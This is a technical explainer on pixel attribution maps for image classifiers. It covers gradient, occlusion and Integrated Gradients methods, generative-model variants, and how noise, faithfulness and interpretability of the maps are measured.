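# Pixel attribution maps from generative models: cleaner, region-like explanations of image classifiers

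## What a pixel attribution map is and how it is computed

A pixel attribution map gives each pixel of an image a number that records how much it contributed to an image classifier's output. It is also called a saliency map or heatmap. Developers use these maps to check whether a network that recognises dogs relies on the dog or on the grass behind it. A doctor could use one to find which part of a retinal photograph influenced a network's disease grade.

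The oldest way to make a map takes a single derivative and usually produces scattered bright dots. Covering parts of the image with a grey patch gives smoother maps, but the classifier then has to score images unlike those in its training set. Researchers have tried to fix both problems with generative models, neural networks that produce realistic images. These fixes build on four simpler methods: the raw gradient, gradient times input, occlusion and Integrated Gradients.

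### Class scores and the question a map answers

An image classifier takes in an image as a long list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, 150,528 numbers in all. The classifier's output is one number per class, the class score or logit, written $S_c(x)$ for class $c$ and image $x$. A final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

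$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Maps usually explain a class's score rather than its probability, since the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score of "wolf" fell. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives this reason for using scores when searching for images that maximise a class score, and reports that maximising the probability produced less striking images. The formulas below work for either quantity.

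A pixel attribution map shows how much each pixel in an image contributed to the score for a given class. Much of the disagreement between methods comes from defining "contribute" differently, but some of the visible difference between maps comes from how they are displayed. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual colouring, with red for pixels that raise the score and blue for pixels that lower it, but many maps omit the sign. The values for a pixel's three colour channels also have to be combined into one number. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest magnitude of the three, while *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) adds them up.

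### The raw gradient and gradient times input

Suppose the class score were a weighted sum of pixel values, $S_c(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. The weight $w_i$ would then give the importance of pixel $i$. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

$$S_c(x) \approx S_c(x_0) + \sum_i w_i\,(x_i - x_{0,i}), \qquad w_i = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x_0}$$

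The array of these derivatives is the raw gradient. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, as in training, except that the derivatives are with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. A large value means that a small change to that pixel would affect the score a lot.

Such maps carry information about where the object is. Simonyan and colleagues turned theirs into object outlines with a colour-segmentation step and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where they reached 46.4% error. The winner, which was trained on location labels, reached 29.9%. The maps still look speckled, which Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* attributes to derivatives that fluctuate at small scales. A method named SmoothGrad averages out these fluctuations over noisy copies of the image.

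A deeper problem is that sensitivity differs from contribution. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a person who holds two investments and whose capital in ten years will be $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so another dollar should go into the second investment. But if the person has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the ranking reverses, because the first contributes \$105,000 of the final sum and the second only \$10,000. Someone who asks why a classifier called this picture a dog normally wants to know how much each pixel contributed.

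Gradient times input is the cheapest step in that direction:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar and colleagues describe the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. For a linear model the estimate is exact. The product also tends to look sharper than the gradient alone, but a sharper map does not necessarily explain the classifier better. Ancona and colleagues note that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the input photograph itself.

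### Occlusion by a grey patch

A perturbation method skips the derivative, alters the image and records what happens. In its simplest form, occlusion, a grey square covers a patch $P$ and the patch receives the drop in score:

$$R_P = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[P=\text{grey}]})$$

The square then moves to the next position, and the process repeats until the scores cover the image. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used this method, recording the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in an upper layer of the network responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on the wheel. The great advantage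 of occlusion is that it measures effects on the output.

Covering patches one at a time is slow because the network must run again for each position, and some perturbation methods take hours for a single image. The result also depends on the size of the patch. In Ancona and colleagues' examples, the map focused on the main subject only when the squares were larger. Because only one patch is covered at a time, the method can also miss important patches. If either of two patches is enough for the classification, covering one changes the score little, so both look unimportant.

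### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Derivatives fail in a related way when the score has levelled off. For example, the score $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ rises until $x$ reaches 1 and is flat from there on. It increases from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$, the comparison point that stands for "nothing there", and the actual input, $x = 2$. Since $x$ is the only input, it must be responsible for the increase. Yet the derivative at 2 is 0, so the raw gradient and gradient times input both assign $x$ an attribution of 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients (IG), gives this example in slightly different notation.

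The output of real networks flattens too. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, gradually faded in a photograph and plotted the output of the network Inception V4. The score of the correct class rose early and then hardly moved. A derivative at the full photograph is taken on the flat part of that curve, so it doesn't reflect the earlier rise.

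IG collects derivatives along the whole fade instead. It needs a baseline image $x'$, a reference image that stands for absent information, and the straight line from there to the input, $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the score changes along this line at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} S_c(\gamma(\alpha)) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial S_c(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}$$

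Each pixel has its own term in the sum. Adding up a pixel's term over the whole line gives its score in the map:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Because the terms together make up the entire rate of change, their integrals together make up the entire change:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

This is completeness. The pixel scores sum to the difference in class score between the input and the baseline image, with nothing left over.

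In the example, the derivative of $\min(x,1)$ is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The integral is therefore ½, the distance is 2, and IG gives $2 \times ½ = 1$, the whole change in score. Software approximates the integral with a sum. Five evenly spaced steps give an IG of 0.8 here, and twenty-five give 0.96. Completeness requires a total of 1, so comparing the result with 1 shows how accurate the approximation is. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the correct total, and they advise adding steps when the error is larger.

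IG and occlusion also give different results in an example with two inputs. Suppose the score is $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ at the point (1, 1), so either input alone would give the same score. The table shows each method's attributions, with 0 representing an absent input.

| Method | Formula | min(x, 1) at x = 2 | min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | ∂S/∂xᵢ | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ | 0 | 0 and 0 |
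| Occlusion, one input at a time | S(x) − S(x with xᵢ = 0) | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · average of ∂S/∂xᵢ along the line | 1 | ½ and ½ |

Occlusion is correct in the last column, because removing either input alone does not change the score. But a single number per pixel cannot represent interactions between pixels. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they studied, including gradient times input, occlusion and IG, can match the score change for every possible set of removed pixels unless the model behaves linearly.

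IG also has the dummy property, which means that a pixel the classifier never uses receives zero credit. If the score does not depend on a pixel, the derivative with respect to that pixel is zero everywhere along the line, so the integral is zero too. The raw gradient also has this property. The property may rule out little in an ordinary network, where nearly every pixel affects the score, but it matters more when another model helps make the map. A step that smooths or reshapes credit can move some of it onto pixels the classifier never uses.

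None of this depends on the line being straight. For any smooth path $\gamma$ from the baseline image to the input, the score

$$R_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

satisfies both completeness and the dummy property. The two endpoints fix the total, and the route between them decides how the pixels share it. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line on grounds of symmetry: two pixels that play interchangeable roles and have equal values should get equal credit. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims that IG is unique. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the case with several new sets of conditions, one of which combines completeness, linearity and the dummy property with a condition called symmetric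 monotonicity. So the straight line has good credentials, but only for those who accept the conditions.

### Choosing the baseline image

IG's attributions depend on the baseline image. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the product $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives each input ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1, because only the second input changes. Both results are correct, since each explains the change from a different baseline.

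For image classifiers, the usual baseline is a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues say the baseline should have a score near zero and carry no signal of its own. A score near zero is not enough by itself, because a photograph of a microscope with a tiny engineered disturbance added can score zero for "elephant", yet a map that starts from it would mix traces of the microscope into the explanation. Black images and random noise both meet the two conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred black partly because it can give cleaner pictures of edges.

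With a black baseline image, a black pixel gets no credit however much the classifier depends on it, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero wherever a pixel equals the baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues show a correctly classified killer whale whose black parts stay dark in the map. They compare it to a patient with a blood sugar reading of zero, which is fatal but would receive no importance if measured from a baseline of zero. A baseline of another colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour. Giving no credit is in a sense correct, since absent features should get none, but black pixels can also be part of the object, as they are in the whale.

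Each alternative baseline has a drawback. A blurred copy of the photograph represents missing detail intuitively, but pixels that resemble their neighbours tend to receive little attribution. With the image farthest from the input in pixel values, no pixel is overlooked for matching the baseline, but that image still contains a lot of information about the original. Random noise will match the input at a few pixels by chance. Averaging over many noise images, or over many photographs from the training set, reduces the effect of these matches but requires more computation.

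### The data manifold

Almost every way of choosing an image's 150,528 numbers produces static. The arrays that look like real images form a thin, curved set called the data manifold. It is thin because a photograph can change realistically in far fewer ways than it has pixels, such as when the dog turns its head, the light shifts or the camera moves. It is curved because mixing two photographs pixel by pixel gives a double exposure instead of another realistic photograph. The directions of small realistic changes to a given photograph make up the manifold's tangent space at that photograph.

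A picture of a dog with a flat grey square over its face lies outside this set, as does a picture with one half greyed out, because cameras hardly ever produce such images. An evenly darkened photograph, like those IG passes through on its way from black, is a milder case. It could pass for an underexposed shot at half brightness, but much less so at one-twentieth. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) write in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* that "some argue" gradients are unreliable at such points, and the hedge seems right.

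The concern behind it is reasonable, because training adjusts a classifier on real photographs and leaves its behaviour on other inputs largely unconstrained. If covering a face with a grey square lowers the score, the cause may be the missing face or the strange square. The size of the problem depends on the method and the data. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, two inputs are always equal in the real data, so setting only one of them to zero creates a case that never occurs, whereas moving in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) keeps them equal.

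It is also hard to remove a pixel's information while keeping the image realistic. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested noise, flat colours, local shuffling and several other replacements for removed pixels. The replacements that removed the most information also made the image least like the network's training data. Filling the gap with a generative model did not solve this problem, perhaps because realistic content adds information of its own.

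### Five kinds of generative model

A generative model learns from a collection of images to produce new ones that resemble them, and so approximates the data manifold. Work on attribution maps uses five kinds of generative model.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called the latent code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the codes close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, so that neighbouring codes decode to similar images. Training this way usually makes the decoded images somewhat blurry.

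In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator network turns random codes into images, and a discriminator network learns to distinguish these images from real photographs. Training the two against each other can produce very sharp images. But a standard GAN has no encoder, so finding the code for an existing photograph requires a separate search or an additional network.

An inpainter fills a hole in an image so that the filling fits its surroundings. It may be a GAN, a diffusion model or another kind of network. A hole usually has many plausible fillings.

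A diffusion model is trained on photographs with increasing amounts of random noise added, and it learns to estimate the noise to remove at each level. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many steps. Some versions use no randomness after the start, so software can run the steps backwards to find the noise image that corresponds to a given photograph.

A flow model learns a velocity for every point in image space at every moment. Following these velocities turns a noise image continuously into a realistic one. It too can run in reverse. The paths may be nearly straight or strongly curved, depending on the training.

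### Where a generative model can enter

One use of a generative model is to replace the grey patch with an in-fill, which is content that an inpainter generates for the removed region based on the rest of the image. The drop in score is then the difference between the classifier's scores on the original photograph and on another plausible photograph.

A model can instead produce a counterfactual image, which is a realistic, minimally changed version of the input that the classifier assigns to another class. A map can mark the pixels that differ between the two images, or it can be computed with IG using the counterfactual as the baseline.

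A generative model can also help filter the gradient itself. The model gives an estimate of the tangent space, the directions in which real images vary. Keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along those directions may remove the speckle.

A generative model can also supply the path for IG. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several such methods, including Manifold Integrated Gradients, which moves through the latent space of a generative model, and Denoising Diffusion Path, which uses a diffusion model. These methods aim to make every image along the path look real. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026), which proposes a path from a flow model, does not claim to prove that the path stays on the data manifold, and notes that a proof would first require a definition of the manifold and a test for membership. These paths also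 often start from a noise image instead of a black one. Kavak and Wachinger point out that the baseline image and the path then change together, so either could be the reason for a better map.

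## What noise, clustering, faithfulness and interpretability mean, and how they are measured

Papers on attribution maps from generative models claim four kinds of improvement. A map may have less noise, meaning less erratic variation between neighbouring pixels. It may be more clustered, with the high scores gathered in a few connected regions. It may be more faithful, meaning that it better reflects what the classifier computes, regardless of how the map looks. Or it may be more interpretable, meaning that a person who sees it understands the classifier better.

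A tidy map can look trustworthy and still be wrong about the classifier. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) compared attribution methods with a simple edge detector, which scores each pixel by how much it differs from its eight neighbours and does not use the classifier. The first test measured how well each map separated the object from the background in photographs from the Open Images collection, with 0.5 as chance. The edge detector scored 0.606, IG 0.557 and the raw gradient 0.505. The second test showed the classifier only the regions each map ranked highest and recorded its confidence. Here the edge detector came last with 0.537, behind IG at 0.694 and the raw gradient at 0.595.

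A speckled map can also be correct. Suppose a classifier's score is the sum of every second pixel, in a chessboard pattern. The correct map has the same pattern, and smoothing it would move half the credit onto pixels the classifier ignores, which violates the dummy property. Photographs of diabetic eye disease are a milder case, because the signs of disease can be tiny and scattered. Kapishnikov and colleagues combined IG with SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image. Agreement with human annotations rose from 0.669 to 0.781 for a ResNet on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, but fell from 0.833 to 0.637 on retina images.

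Interpretability is the hardest of the four to measure because it depends on the reader. Only experiments with people test it directly. Automatic measures use proxies, such as whether the map highlights the object an annotator outlined.

### Where the speckle comes from

Many image classifiers use the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, which means its score surface consists of a huge number of flat facets joined at creases. The gradient is constant on each facet and jumps at the creases, so two almost identical images can have quite different gradients.

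Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tested this explanation by replacing the ReLU with softplus, which rounds off its corner:

$$\mathrm{softplus}(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right)$$

As $\beta$ grows, the curve approaches the ReLU. They trained otherwise identical networks with different values of $\beta$ and computed the expected frequency of each gradient map, which is the average of its spatial frequencies weighted by their power. Speckle raises the expected frequency, which rose with $\beta$ on all four image sets. On one of them, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it was 0.390 for the ReLU network and 0.202 for a network with $\beta = 0.9$, on the paper's scale. The effect is large, though these were plain convolutional networks without modern refinements.

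Depth may contribute too. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how closely the gradient at one input resembles the gradient at another. They proved that in a plain ReLU network with random weights, the correlation halves with every layer, falling to $1/2^L$ after $L$ layers. They also plotted gradients for networks that take a single number as input. As the input changed, the gradient of a network with one hidden layer resembled a random walk, while that of a 24-layer network resembled static. They call this shattering. Skip connections, which carry signals around layers, slow it down. In a ResNet that also rescales its signals at each layer, the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$.

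Shattering is a limited explanation of speckle. The proof applies to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to lessen during training. Shattering also concerns gradients at different inputs, whereas speckle is variation between the pixels of one map. It accounts well for maps that change completely after a tiny change to the photograph, and so for the success of averaging over noisy copies, but less well for differences between neighbouring pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the number of layers had little effect on how quickly the high frequencies in their gradients decayed.

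*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the speckle to the steps that shrink the image inside a network. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window. During backpropagation, that value's position receives the window's whole gradient and the others get zero, which produces a checkerboard pattern. Average pooling shares the gradient evenly across the window. In a ResNet50, the high-frequency content of the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step. The same trend appeared in an untrained copy, so training cannot be its source. A version with average pooling behaved clearly differently. Strides, where a filter skips positions as it moves across the image, also add high frequencies. Vision transformers must have some other source of speckle, since filtering out high frequencies helped their maps less.

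IG adds another source of noise because it collects gradients along a path. Kapishnikov and colleagues faded in a photograph from black and found that the gradients stayed large even after the output levelled off at about 30% brightness. Most of each gradient therefore pointed in directions unrelated to the fade. These irrelevant parts add up over many steps instead of cancelling, because gradients at different steps resemble one another.

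To measure the effect, they ran IG around closed loops, from a photograph through two random points and back. Completeness requires the scores for a loop to sum to zero, and they argue that each pixel's score should be zero as well. On an Inception network, IG's mean squared error was $5.9 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ for their own method, whose path avoids large gradients. But the argument for zero relies on an average over all possible loops, so a nonzero score on one loop isn't necessarily a mistake.

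### Whether the speckle is noise at all

Muzellec and colleagues treat high frequencies in the gradient as noise. They predicted how the classifier's output would respond to a small change in the image, first using the full gradient and then using the gradient with its high frequencies removed. The predictions were almost equally good, so they concluded that the high frequencies carry no useful information.

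Mehrpanah and colleagues hold the opposite view. A network with sharp creases really does depend on fine detail, sometimes on individual pixels, and a speckled gradient reports this correctly. They derive a link between the two for data such as images, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar: the sharper the transitions in the network, the stronger the high frequencies in its gradient. A smoothed map, on this view, describes a smoother substitute classifier $\tilde f$ instead of the real classifier $f$. They define the "explanation gap" as the difference between the two gradients, added up over the training data:

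$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde f) = \int \lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x) \rVert^2 \, dx$$

The substitute is usually implicit, so they estimate the gap from the change in expected frequency. SmoothGrad changed the expected frequency by 0.104 on the ReLU network and by 0.005 on the softplus network, which had little speckle to remove.

The gap measures faithfulness to the gradient, so it is zero by definition for the raw gradient and can never count against it. But the gradient itself can miss a pixel's contribution where the score has levelled off.

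Whether the speckle in a map is noise depends on whether the map should describe changes to single pixels or the changes that real images undergo. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have derivatives of +5 and −4. Brightening only the first by a small unit raises the score by 5, and brightening only the second lowers it by 4. Brightening both, as a change in the light would, raises it by only 1. A smoothed map that gives each pixel ½ predicts this joint change correctly but is wrong about each pixel alone.

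### Measuring noise and clustering

The simplest measure of both is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of a map $m$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(m) = \sum_{p \sim q} |m_p - m_q|$$

The sum runs over every pair of horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels $p$ and $q$. A row of eight pixels with scores 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has a total variation of 7. The same scores rearranged as 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 have a total variation of 1. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) uses the formula as a penalty during optimisation to obtain connected regions. Total variation is of little use without a second measure, because a blank map would get the best score.

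It also penalises a map for following the outline of an object. A structure-aware version in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* corrects this by discounting changes that coincide with edges in the image $I$:

$$\mathrm{SATV}(m) = \sum_{u,v} \lVert \nabla m_{u,v} \rVert_1 \, e^{-\alpha \lVert \nabla I_{u,v} \rVert_2}, \qquad \alpha = 10$$

Here $\nabla$ stands for differences between neighbouring pixels. In a flat part of the photograph, the exponential is 1 and every change in the map counts in full. Where the image changes by 0.3, the exponential is about 0.05, so changes in the map count for about 5% of their size. The drawback is that the correction also discounts the changes in an edge detector's output, since they fall exactly where the image changes.

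Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, borrow two noise estimators from photography. The simpler one passes a small filter over the map:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 4 & -2 \\ 1 & -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The filter gives zero on flat areas, steady slopes and straight horizontal or vertical edges, but responds strongly to an isolated dot. Averaging its squared output and dividing by 36, the sum of its squared entries, estimates the noise variance $\sigma^2$. The reported score is $-\log_{10}\sigma^2$, so a higher score means a cleaner map, and each extra point means ten times less noise variance. Dividing every value in a map by ten would add two points, so maps must be on a common scale before their scores are compared. Like total variation, the score is better for emptier maps. Myana and colleagues' method has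 a setting that spreads credit more evenly, and the noise score kept improving as they turned it up, long after the map had started to get worse at picking out the important pixels. They warn that low noise does not guarantee faithfulness.

### Deletion, insertion and DiffID

The usual tests of faithfulness alter the image and measure how the classifier's output changes. The deletion test removes pixels in order of their score, highest first, and records the probability of the class after each step. If the map gives the highest scores to the pixels that most affect the classification, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve (AUC) is small. *Playing the network backward* (2026) removes 1,568 pixels at a time, which takes 32 steps for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

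An image with only four pixels is enough to show the calculation. Two maps rank the pixels in opposite orders.

| Pixels removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Second map | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.638 |

Each step covers a quarter of the horizontal axis, so its area is a quarter of the average of the probabilities at its two ends. The total area is (0.7 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.325 for the first map and (0.875 + 0.825 + 0.6 + 0.25) / 4, or about 0.638, for the second. The first map is better, because its top pixel alone takes the probability from 0.9 to 0.5.

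Insertion instead starts with every pixel removed and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that inserting the most important pixels is the same as removing the least important ones, provided both tests use the same fill. The first map's insertion curve is therefore the second map's deletion curve read backwards, with an area of 0.638. DiffID, which is insertion AUC minus deletion AUC, is 0.638 − 0.325 = 0.313 for the first map and −0.313 for the second.

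These scores depend only on the order of the pixels. A map that gives 99% of the credit to one pixel gets the same score as a map that spreads it almost evenly, if the ranking is the same. Smoothing a map can also improve its insertion score but worsen its deletion score. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) reports this effect from blurring. In *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), a smoother version of the attribution method DeepLift scored 2.14% higher on insertion but also 11.8% higher on deletion, where lower is better. A likely reason is that a connected patch shows the classifier a recognisable part of the object, while scattered deletions damage texture all over the image. DiffID combines the two scores into one number, which hides this trade-off.

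### How the fill changes the score

Tests must replace removed pixels with other values, because the classifier needs a value at every position. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) follows a common convention in which deletion ends with a black image and insertion starts from a blurred one. Other papers use mid-grey or the image's mean colour. All of these produce images unlike the training photographs, so a drop in probability is ambiguous, as it is in occlusion. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) finds that this departure from the training data makes scores unreliable and can rank poor maps above better ones.

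The choice of fill can change which method scores best. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* compared several versions of IG on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. A path from a diffusion model had the best deletion score when zeros replaced the pixels, and a path from a flow model had the best score when a blurred copy replaced them. With zeros, the scores were very close, 0.444 and 0.456, and they varied between images by almost 1, so neither path was clearly better. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) averages the results for black and blurred fills, on the grounds that blurring avoids the artificial edges that black pixels create.

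In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, however, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found the same trends with every fill they tried, including black, blurred and noisy ones. They compared ten methods, and changing the fill should affect large differences between methods less than small ones.

Filling removed regions with an inpainter keeps the test images realistic, but it can give an advantage to maps made with the same inpainter. If a map was made by replacing regions with in-fills and recording the drop in the class score, a test that removes the top regions in the same way repeats the measurement that produced the map. Any quirk of the inpainter, such as a tendency to fill ambiguous areas with grass, affects both in the same way. Muzellec and colleagues suspect that perturbation methods have a similar advantage in ordinary deletion tests, since occlusion and deletion do nearly the same thing.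 The advantage can't be overwhelming, though, because in their own results occlusion had a DiffID of only 0.20 on a ResNet50, while RISE, which covers many random regions at once, reached 0.41.

An inpainter can also restore an isolated missing pixel almost perfectly from its neighbours, so the classifier loses almost no information, but it can't recover a face from the surrounding lawn. A region-like map will therefore tend to score better than a speckled one under this fill, even if both describe the classifier equally well. Filling with black pixels can favour speckled maps instead. A fair comparison would use several fills, including at least one that wasn't used to make any of the maps.

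### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) tries to distinguish accuracy lost because evidence is missing from accuracy lost because the altered images are unfamiliar to the classifier. Its procedure, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour and trains a new network on the altered images. Because the new network has seen such images in training, a loss of accuracy should mean that the replacement removed useful information.

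Removing the pixels chosen by the raw gradient or IG lowered the new network's accuracy no more than removing random ones. Combining the maps of noisy copies by averaging their squares or taking their variance did much better. Images were also highly redundant. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, a retrained ResNet-50 still classified about 63% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 77% for intact images.

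ROAR tests a different classifier from the one the map explains. If the original relied on a dog's face and the retrained network can recognise the dog from its tail, accuracy stays high even though the map was correct. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class, since the new network can learn to recognise a bird from a bird-shaped hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that this leak distorts rankings and proposed filling the holes with a noisy blend of neighbouring pixels, which hides the outline and makes retraining unnecessary. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* notes that insertion and deletion have the same leak, but still includes a ROAR test on CIFAR-10.

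*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) offers a compromise that takes less compute. It divides each image into 16 patches and fine-tunes the classifier on a mixture in which half the images are missing one random patch. This puts images with a single deleted patch within the training distribution, and one training run serves every attribution method. However, the test covers only single deletions, so it misses cases where either of two patches would be enough to classify the image.

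### Randomising the classifier

Another kind of test checks whether a map depends on the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 network with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that explains what the network has learned should then change beyond recognition. They compared the maps from before and after using rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks could memorise these labels with over 95% accuracy, but learned nothing that helped them classify new images.

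The raw gradient and SmoothGrad passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values on the backward pass and produces crisp outlines. Its maps hardly changed when the upper layers were randomized, so they were closer to edge detection than to explanation. Maps from IG and gradient times input still looked like the photograph because both methods multiply by pixel values, although their rankings changed.

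Later work questioned the test but did not refute it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images and task confounds the results. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that randomising from the top leaves the strength of signals in the network largely intact, so a map may legitimately stay similar. They also found that the similarity measures favour noisy maps, because random noise patterns do not resemble each other. Failing the check is therefore a warning sign, but passing it is weak evidence of a map's quality. Muzellec and colleagues repeated the check after filtering high frequencies out of the gradient, and no method's pass or fail result changed.

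### Objects and classes

The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring pixel. A map scores a hit if that pixel falls inside the annotated object, and the final score is the share of hits over many images. Other localisation measures compare the whole highlighted area with the object's outline, for example by intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. These overlap measures suit region-like maps. Both kinds of measure assume that the classifier relies on the object. If it recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a faithful map highlights the snow and scores badly, even though it reveals a fault that a developer would want to find.

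Another check compares the maps for two classes on the same image. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the dog map and the cat map should differ. If they are nearly identical, they probably reflect the content of the photograph more than the classifier's decision. There is no ideal degree of similarity, because the classifier may use much the same pixels to recognize a husky and a malamute, and two maps of pure noise would also look distinct.

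Elisha and colleagues object that deletion and insertion follow only one class at a time and so can't tell whether a map explains "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?". One of the measures they propose instead removes the highlighted pixels and tracks the difference between two classes' probabilities:

$$\mathrm{CCS} = \mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\left[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\right]$$

Here $x_\alpha$ is the image without the top fraction $\alpha$ of pixels in a map that explains why the classifier ranked $B$ above $A$. If these pixels favoured $B$, removing them should shift the classifier's output towards $A$ and raise the score.

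### When the measures disagree

Myana and colleagues' results for a ResNet101 show how far the measures can diverge. IDGI is a variant of IG that weights pixels by their squared gradients, and ERIG is Myana and colleagues' own method. The last column is the difference between the previous two columns.

| Method | Noise score (higher is cleaner) | IoU with object | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | DiffID |
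|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 6.59 | 0.078 | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.007 |
| SmoothGrad | 10.14 | 0.129 | 0.183 | 0.514 | −0.331 |
| IDGI | 9.43 | 0.021 | 0.492 | 0.321 | 0.171 |
| ERIG | 16.81 | 0.162 | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.162 |

SmoothGrad's maps have over a thousand times less noise variance than IG's and match the object better, but they do worse on both insertion and deletion. IDGI has the best insertion and deletion scores and the worst match with the object. ERIG does well on all these measures, so cleanness and faithfulness don't have to conflict. But its advantage over the next-best method across all the networks is about 28% on localisation and only 0.44% on the faithfulness measures, so someone who judged by appearance would greatly overestimate the gain in faithfulness.

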